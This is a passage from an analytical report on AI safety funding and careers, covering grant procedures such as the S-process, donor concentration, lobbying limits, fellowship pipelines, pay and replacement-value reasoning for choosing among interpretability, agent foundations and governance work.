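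Averaging the two recommenders' numbers would have left the theorist with nothing, because the theorist's first $100,000 averages 4.5, below the policy group's 8 and 6 and the laboratory's 6.5 and 5. The S-process therefore favours work that one evaluator strongly believes in, which helps unusual theory and contested advocacy. In 2025, for example, evaluators in the fund's Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million for MIRI, while those in its Main Track recommended $46,000. The fund also adds an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves, but it allocated only about a tenth of that year's money this way.

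The 2026 round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, according to Manifund. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. These tracks don't correspond to lines of work. The 88 grants of the 2025 round, worth $34.33 million, can be sorted by what each recipient mainly does:

| Line of work | Low | High | What the low figure counts | What the high figure adds |
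|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $0.3M (1%) | $1.2M (3%) | Timaeus | FAR.AI |
| Agent foundations | $0.4M (1%) | $1.7M (5%) | Agent Foundations Field Network; CORAL | Research led by John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor and Eisenstat |
| Governance, including pause work | $12.8M (37%) | $18.3M (53%) | 24 grants for policy, law and advocacy, including MIRI's | AI Futures Project; Palisade Research; five others |

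Governance received far more than agent foundations or interpretability. Agent foundations received slightly more than interpretability in both columns, although McAleese's lists contain 15 times as many interpretability researchers as agent foundations researchers. This is partly because AI companies pay their own interpretability teams, which don't need the fund's money.

The S-process works only if the curves reflect what recommenders believe. If Ben had mistakenly entered 0 for the policy group's second $100,000, the software would have given that money to the theorist. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from that year's round reports that an experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the recommender objected. The recommender also complains of faulty software, a five-month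 wait for decisions, and a workload well above the promised 30 hours. Even so, the recommender guesses that the fund achieves more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

According to a correction from the fund's side, recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. The fund also has a faster route, in which about 40 people can each approve small "speculation grants" from their own budgets. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Lightcone Commons, a newer funder, has redesigned the S-process to take less time and hopes to run a round every month.

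### Government and pooled calls

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with money from government, charities and companies. Researchers submit proposals, experts review them, and the institute allocates the money. Successful projects may also get computing and expert support. At its usual grant sizes, the fund could pay for 27 to 540 projects.

Expert review favours work that fits an established academic discipline. A mathematician with a university post can find a suitable topic in the project's list of subjects, and reviewers can judge the proof, but a theorist who is still trying to define "agent" will find it harder to persuade them. Interpretability researchers can apply to other calls, including the US programme AI Forge, which accepts abstracts only from US universities. Governments are unlikely to pay people to lobby them, so campaigners for a pause have little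 to gain from any of these calls.

Pooled calls can also be slow. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that contributes to the Alignment Project, closed its own interpretability call in May 2026 and planned to announce decisions that summer. By 1 November it had not named any recipients.

### A preference for results that are easy to write up

All four procedures depend on someone understanding a proposal quickly. The recommender who criticised the S-process read no application in full and says colleagues often worked from AI summaries. Relying on quick reads and summaries favours proposals that are easy to summarise, such as a new benchmark with a clear score, over those that need ten pages to explain why a problem exists. The fund replied that shorter forms would attract more careless applications, which would compete with careful ones for evaluators' attention.

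Within interpretability, Open Philanthropy preferred substantially new methods to small changes that raise the score on an established measure. For moonshots, it offered planning grants of three or six months to develop an idea into a full proposal. These grants give applicants more time to work out an unclear idea, but applicants still have to make a persuasive case for it in writing.

A funder can detect a bias toward quick results by comparing recipients with applicants. If 30 percent of applicants promise a measurable result within a year, but 70 percent of recipients do, the selection procedure favours quick results. That may be right for a funder with short timelines, but the funder should choose it deliberately.

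### Dependence on a few donors

Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and he and Moskovitz were the only donors in 2026. With so few donors, one decision can affect a whole line of work. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing its grants, the fund withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. His grant the year before was about 15 percent of the high figure for agent foundations. Donors are free to make such decisions, but researchers with nowhere else to apply have reason to be careful about what they say, including about their donors.

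The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds can also refuse to process a grant that recommenders support. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants in 2026. Three of the four organisations it names had received money in the 2025 round, so some applicants' prospects depended partly on the opinions of groups that compete with them for grants. The company says the opinions were not binding. It had first said the panel could veto grants, a mistake for which its chief executive took responsibility.

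The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to bring in other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its recommenders would have made with more money. The fund also offers matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up 28 percent of the 2025 total, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the simulation. None of the seven grants counted as agent foundations in the table included one. Theorists who know few other donors may have been unable to take the risk. If so, pledges meant to reduce dependence on the fund favoured groups that already depended on it less.

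### Ties to AI companies

OpenAI is contributing about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence selection and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed. This arrangement protects the current round, but the institute may want OpenAI to contribute again. An outsider could check whether proposals that might embarrass OpenAI succeed as often as others of similar quality.

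The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to an AI company. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of that programme's grants, so outsiders could not check whether it avoids funding OpenAI's critics.

Other funders have tried to remove the conflict. Coefficient gives away its shares in AI companies, and Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Astralis's rule protects its independence but would exclude much of the new wealth that a stock market listing of Anthropic or OpenAI could create.

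### Legal limits on lobbying

American tax law makes it harder for foundations to fund campaigns than research. A private foundation pays a tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying, although it can give general support to a charity that lobbies. The charity's own lobbying is also limited. Under the fixed scale that most public charities can choose, one that spends $2 million a year can use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying. The maximum for a charity of any size is $1 million, and at most a quarter of a charity's allowance can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. These charities can't support or oppose candidates at all.

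A charity can avoid the cap on lobbying by setting up a sister organisation that may lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety has one, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the sister organisation and $289,000 for the charity. Foundations that avoid such organisations will tend to fund policy papers and fellowships, and leave work on bills and campaigns to pause AI development to individual donors. They might then fund several reports on what a law should contain but nobody to negotiate the final text.

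Funders' own caution limits some grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said it closed in 2026 partly because of institutional friction over grants for policy-related work and for individuals. The friction affected theorists as well as advocates, since many theorists work alone. The company behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. According to the recommender who criticised the S-process, the fund's new rules to limit advocacy grants wasted evaluators' time and left applicants unsure whether they qualified.

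### Grants too short for theory

AI Forge's awards last one year, and Coefficient's governance call offered one or two years of funding. An interpretability team can finish several experiments in that time, but a theorist may need much longer. Suppose a theorist needs six years and has an 80 percent chance of each renewal. With one-year grants, the theorist has to win five renewals, and the chance of winning all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With three-year grants, the theorist needs only one renewal, so the chance is 80 percent.

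The S-process makes continuity harder because nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. A new set of recommenders may not know why their predecessors supported a slow project. Coefficient makes three-year grants, but its known examples, such as Epoch AI and BlueDot, are established organisations. Longer grants also delay the point at which a funder can stop paying for a failed project. One compromise is to promise three years of money and agree at the start on what the theorist should have learned after 18 months.

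### Checking a finished portfolio

A reviewer can begin by sorting the grants by line of work under a strict rule and a loose one, which gives a range for each line's share, and then comparing those ranges with the funder's intended split. A funder who wanted a fifth of the 2025 Survival and Flourishing Fund round to go to agent foundations would have found that it received between 1 and 5 percent. If the intended share falls outside the range, the funder should find out whether there were too few good applicants or whether the procedure rejected good ones.

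Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, point out that funders commonly evaluate proposals without stating what they are trying to maximise. Suppose one project has a 90 percent chance of doing 2 units of good and another has a 10 percent chance of doing 30. The second has the higher expected value, 3 units against 1.8. But a panel that averages marks out of ten for feasibility and importance might give the first project 9 and 3 and the second 1 and 10, and so choose the first. The reviewer should also check the scoring system by rescoring a few grants by expected value and seeing whether the order changes.

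The reviewer can check how much funding depends on one person by removing each donor and evaluator from the calculation in turn. Without the Freedom Track's evaluators, Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, would have kept $12,000 of its $1.01 million in 2025 unless others had stepped in. Such a grant may still be good, but the funder should know whose judgement it depends on.

The reviewer can learn more from rejected proposals than from successful ones, and should record why each of the 20 that came closest to being funded failed. If evaluators thought the work was weak, the procedure worked. If they couldn't understand it or ran out of time, the funder needs different evaluators or more of them. If lawyers objected, another donor might be able to fund the proposal.

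The review should also cover evaluators' ties to applicants and companies. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, were two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, but the track recommended only a small amount for MIRI, which does not suggest that they favoured their employer. A reviewer could also ask whether any grant in the portfolio might produce a finding that would hurt a company the donor holds shares in.

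The reviewer can write down the date each grant's money runs out and the date its first useful result could arrive. If the money runs out first, the funder should extend the grant or name the person who will decide on its renewal.

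## Where an additional researcher adds most

A funder can move a grant from interpretability to governance much faster than an interpretability researcher can become a Senate adviser. Skills transfer badly between these fields, training can take years, and few senior people have time to supervise newcomers. The equal-margin rule therefore works less well for people than for money. A person choosing a career also has to consider who would do the job if they turned it down.

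In late 2025, MATS, which runs a large research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described supervision as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality drops, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they give more weight to the opinion of a colleague who has worked with a candidate than to degrees or publications.

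### What each line asks of newcomers

Of the three fields, interpretability is the easiest to enter for people who can program. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in safety research, including interpretability, that requires neither a PhD nor experience in machine learning. Anthropic's researchers propose and supervise the projects. Jobs putting safety methods into a company's products, by contrast, require senior engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry, and companies mostly fill them with their own staff.

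Agent foundations research requires both mathematical and philosophical skill. Abram Demski, who supervises fellows at MATS, says a person's fit is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". By that measure, someone who rates 5 out of 10 in both would score higher (25) than someone who rates 9 in one and 2 in the other (18). Iliad, which runs programmes in the mathematics of alignment, offers a three-month research fellowship and a separate month-long introductory course that includes agent foundations, according to Udell and colleagues.

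Governance work requires knowing how institutions operate. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how governments make policy, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. These views come from a small part of MATS's 23 interviews. GovAI offers three-month fellowships and one-year posts, and has sent some staff to work temporarily in Britain's technology department and at the OECD.

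Advertised pay differs greatly between interpretability and governance posts. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* offers $350,000 to $850,000 a year. GovAI's *Research Fellow* (2026) offers $134,500 to $170,000 and includes supervising juniors. Oxford Martin School's *Senior Postdoctoral Researcher in AI Verification* (2026) offers £40,178 to £48,700 for work on verifying international AI agreements, and calls for doctoral-level expertise in a technical area of AI. At about $1.35 to the pound, the top of the Oxford range is less than a fifth of Anthropic's minimum.

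Trainees' pay is more even. MATS (2026) offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, and Udell and colleagues list a monthly travel and housing allowance of $6,000 for Iliad's fellows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pays $18,000 or $24,000 for three months, depending on seniority (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*).

| Line of work | FTEs in McAleese's lists | Some places that train newcomers | Pay in a research post |
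|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | MATS, Anthropic | $350,000–$850,000 at Anthropic |
| Agent foundations | 8 | MATS, Iliad | No usual rate; often grants |
| Governance, including pause work | 489 | GovAI, IAPS, Horizon | $134,500–$170,000 at GovAI; £40,178–£48,700 at Oxford |

The headcounts cover filled jobs, not vacancies. GovAI expects its larger operations team to let it add up to 30 staff over the coming years. Resolution is hiring too, but probably for only a few posts in agent foundations.

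### Who applies and where they go

An unsigned analysis, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer 2026 fellowship.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
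| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The offers add up to 186 because applicants could choose several tracks. Some of the 36 people who chose theory probably received a place to do experiments. The empirical track also covers evaluations and other work besides interpretability, so the table doesn't show how many people chose interpretability. A more specific but older figure is that 52 percent of the fellows' presentations at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 featured interpretability.

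The supply of supervisors is also uneven. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 mentors or groups under its empirical track for winter 2027, 12 under policy and governance, and six under theory. Four of the six in theory also appear under the empirical track, and Demski is not among them.

Governance also attracts many newcomers. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, about eight times as many as MATS received for summer 2026, although GovAI's figure covers three rounds and may count some people more than once. Interpretability is crowded compared with other technical research, but a junior applicant may face more competition in governance.

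Many trainees stay in the field. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. An earlier group, from a 2024 MATS programme, had more trouble. Within five months of the programme, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, but 17 percent had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

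In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey (MATS, 2026). Most reported working for AI safety organisations, but successful alumni were more likely to reply, and the figures for jobs at AI companies look inconsistent with the rest. When asked how the fellowship had helped, 32 named research skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A better résumé may help one person get a post that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, so a programme's placement rate exaggerates how much research it adds.

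### The calculation for one person

The effect of taking a job is

gain = (own output − replacement's output) × value of the line + value of what the displaced candidate does elsewhere.

Suppose Maya can work in interpretability or agent foundations (all numbers here are invented). In interpretability she would produce 1.2 units of research a year, and the next candidate would produce 1.1. In agent foundations she would produce 0.8, but nobody else would do the work. Each unit is worth 1.0 in interpretability and 0.5 in agent foundations.

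| Choice | Calculation | Gain before the displaced candidate's work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | (1.2 − 1.1) × 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent foundations | (0.8 − 0) × 0.5 | 0.4 |

Agent foundations comes out ahead, even though Maya is worse at it and each unit of work is worth half as much. But if she takes the interpretability job, the candidate she displaces may do useful work elsewhere. If that work is worth more than 0.3, interpretability comes out ahead instead. If the candidate will either find an equally good post that would otherwise have stayed empty or leave AI safety, the chance of finding such a post has to be above about 27 percent for interpretability to come out ahead.

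Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. This suggests that displaced candidates would contribute little to work on AI risk in the short run, though someone with a PhD may return later as a stronger researcher.

The displaced candidate may also displace someone else. Suppose the person who would have produced 1.1 units takes another job, displacing someone who would have produced 0.9. That person then displaces someone who would have produced 0.7, who leaves the field. Maya's choice has replaced 0.7 units with 1.2, a gain of 0.5, so interpretability is again the better option. In this case, her direct rival's ability matters less than that of the person who leaves the field.

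If the employer would have left the post empty, Maya's gain in interpretability is the full 1.2. The interviews suggest that mainly senior posts stay empty, because employers would rather wait than hire someone they can't supervise. An experienced researcher may therefore be harder to replace in a crowded field than a beginner is in a small one.

Supervision also takes researchers away from their own work. If supervising Maya takes a fifth of the time of a theorist who produces 1.5 units a year, the field loses 0.3 units a year, worth 0.15, and her gain in agent foundations falls from 0.4 to 0.25. In interpretability, the next candidate would have needed similar supervision, so choosing that field adds little to the time lost.

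Nobody can measure the difference between 1.2 and 1.1 in advance. In an analysis of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. A candidate should therefore ignore a small advantage over the next candidate and give more weight to whether there is one.

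### Why newcomers choose interpretability

Interpretability gives beginners quick feedback. They can run an experiment on a public model in an afternoon, often for little money, while a theorist may wait months to learn that a definition doesn't work. The results also suit conference papers. More than 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows, who work on several kinds of safety research, have published work from their fellowship. Papers lead to jobs, and companies pay well for people who understand their models.

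Mentors also attract newcomers. Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That is nearly eight times the number of people McAleese counts in agent foundations. Successful fellows can later supervise others, so a research area that starts with more mentors can keep growing faster.

This crowding is partly wasteful. If 50 beginners each write a paper that slightly improves the same method, the fiftieth paper adds very little, and some of those beginners might have done better work in theory or policy. But they also learn to write code, design experiments and notice when a result is wrong, and they can use these skills in evaluations, monitoring and government testing. Nanda's fellows now study models with simpler methods when those work better, so his training is broader than the name "interpretability" suggests.

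These skills are much less useful for writing a bill or proving a theorem about trust. Interpretability is therefore good training for someone who will stay in experimental work, but a slow way into agent foundations or governance.

This training may also become less valuable. Employers told MATS that they currently want people who can run experiments quickly, but expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a 2024 version of the report had held up, MATS had not formally checked.

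### What it costs to move

Moves between employers are common. Joseph Bloom maintained an interpretability software package, studied under Nanda and now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Geoffrey Irving left the institute for Resolution. Ryan Fugate left as GovAI's director of operations in 2025 and later led Coefficient Giving's search for founders of new organisations. Former GovAI scholars have joined the AI Security Institute and Microsoft.

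These people mostly kept using their main skill when they moved. Switching to a different kind of work is harder, although it happens. Lisa Thiergart, who wanted MIRI to keep doing research, now supervises MATS fellows in systems security. Such a change can be difficult for the people around it, as it was for Demski when MIRI turned to policy.

For someone at a company, the largest cost of switching may be lost pay. Over three months, an interpretability researcher on $350,000 a year would earn $87,500 at the company but $24,000 as a senior fellow at IAPS, a loss of $63,500. A permanent post at the top of GovAI's range would pay $180,000 a year less than the old job, even before counting company shares. The new job may also be short. GovAI's *Visiting Position* is for 12 months and can't be renewed, although scholars can apply for longer posts afterwards.

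Training researchers is relatively cheap for a large funder. A 12-week technical fellowship at MATS costs about $18,000 in stipend and up to $44,000 in computing, before housing, meals, travel and staff. For 100 fellows, the stipends and computing would cost up to $6.2 million, or 0.6 percent of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Finding people to supervise them after the fellowship would be much harder.

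### Is money or talent the tighter limit?

Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It encourages organisations to offer higher salaries, and thinks many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. MATS, which Coefficient helps fund, also calls the field talent-constrained, but it has an interest in this view because it raises money to train people. The employers MATS interviewed reported the same problem, but thousands of applicants were rejected, which shows that the shortage is of people with particular skills.

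AI companies have the money to hire more interpretability researchers, but they are limited by a shortage of senior supervisors and, at some large organisations, by internal caps on headcount. Non-profits in the field could hire more talent if they had more money, because a researcher with an offer from Anthropic may cost them several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Money clearly limited agent foundations in 2024, when Demski was looking for work. In 2026 there is more funding and no shortage of applicants. Iliad (2026) added three fellowship cohorts in applied mathematics for alignment, citing the number and quality of its applicants. The tighter limit now is probably experienced theorists who can supervise these people and judge their work. Only one of the advisers who rated would-be mentors for MATS worked on agent foundations. The next limit may be long-term posts, because a three-month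 fellowship doesn't lead to a career unless someone pays for the following years.

Governance has plenty of applicants for junior research posts but too few people with direct experience of government. GovAI also reports an urgent demand for operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who can work with policymakers. It planned a separate track for these roles in its 2026 summer fellowship in Britain. Research on verifying agreements seems to be limited more by pay, as Oxford is offering less than £49,000 a year for a technical expert.

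An employer can test whether money is limiting its hiring by advertising the same post at a much higher salary. If it gets more applicants it would hire, money was the problem. If the applicants are no better, or nobody has time to supervise them, the employer needs to train supervisors instead.

### Personal fit

Differences between people may matter more than differences between lines of work. Suppose a unit of governance work is worth 1.2. A new graduate who would produce 1.0 units, when the next applicant would produce 0.95, adds 0.05 units, worth 0.06. A former Senate adviser who would produce 1.0 units, when the next applicant would produce 0.5, adds 0.5 units, worth 0.6. The adviser adds ten times as much in the same line of work, so advice to "go into governance" would be good for the adviser and poor for the graduate.

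Fit also varies within technical research. MATS found that interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skill when choosing fellows, while mentors in AI control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A strong engineer with little interest in mathematics might therefore be average at interpretability but excellent at building monitors.

Choosing work by personal fit also protects researchers from errors in ranking the three areas. The value of each area is very uncertain, and someone who spends five years on work they do badly can't get those years back if the ranking changes. Leaving aside who would replace them, someone who is three times as productive in agent foundations as in interpretability should choose agent foundations unless they think a unit of interpretability work is worth more than three times as much as a unit of agent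 foundations work.

People can mistake familiarity with a field for being suited to it. A programmer who has tried only interpretability doesn't know whether they would be good at negotiating a bill, and a salary of $350,000 makes it easy to believe that interpretability suits them best. Being suited to a line of research also doesn't justify pursuing it if the research is worthless. If a theorist becomes convinced that no mathematical theory of agents is possible, being very good at the mathematics is no reason to stay.

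Researchers can test their fit for a line of work before they commit to it. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as they can now. Others said even three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. A candidate who might suit two lines of work could spend a few weeks on a real problem in each, then ask both supervisors who they would hire instead and what that person would do better.
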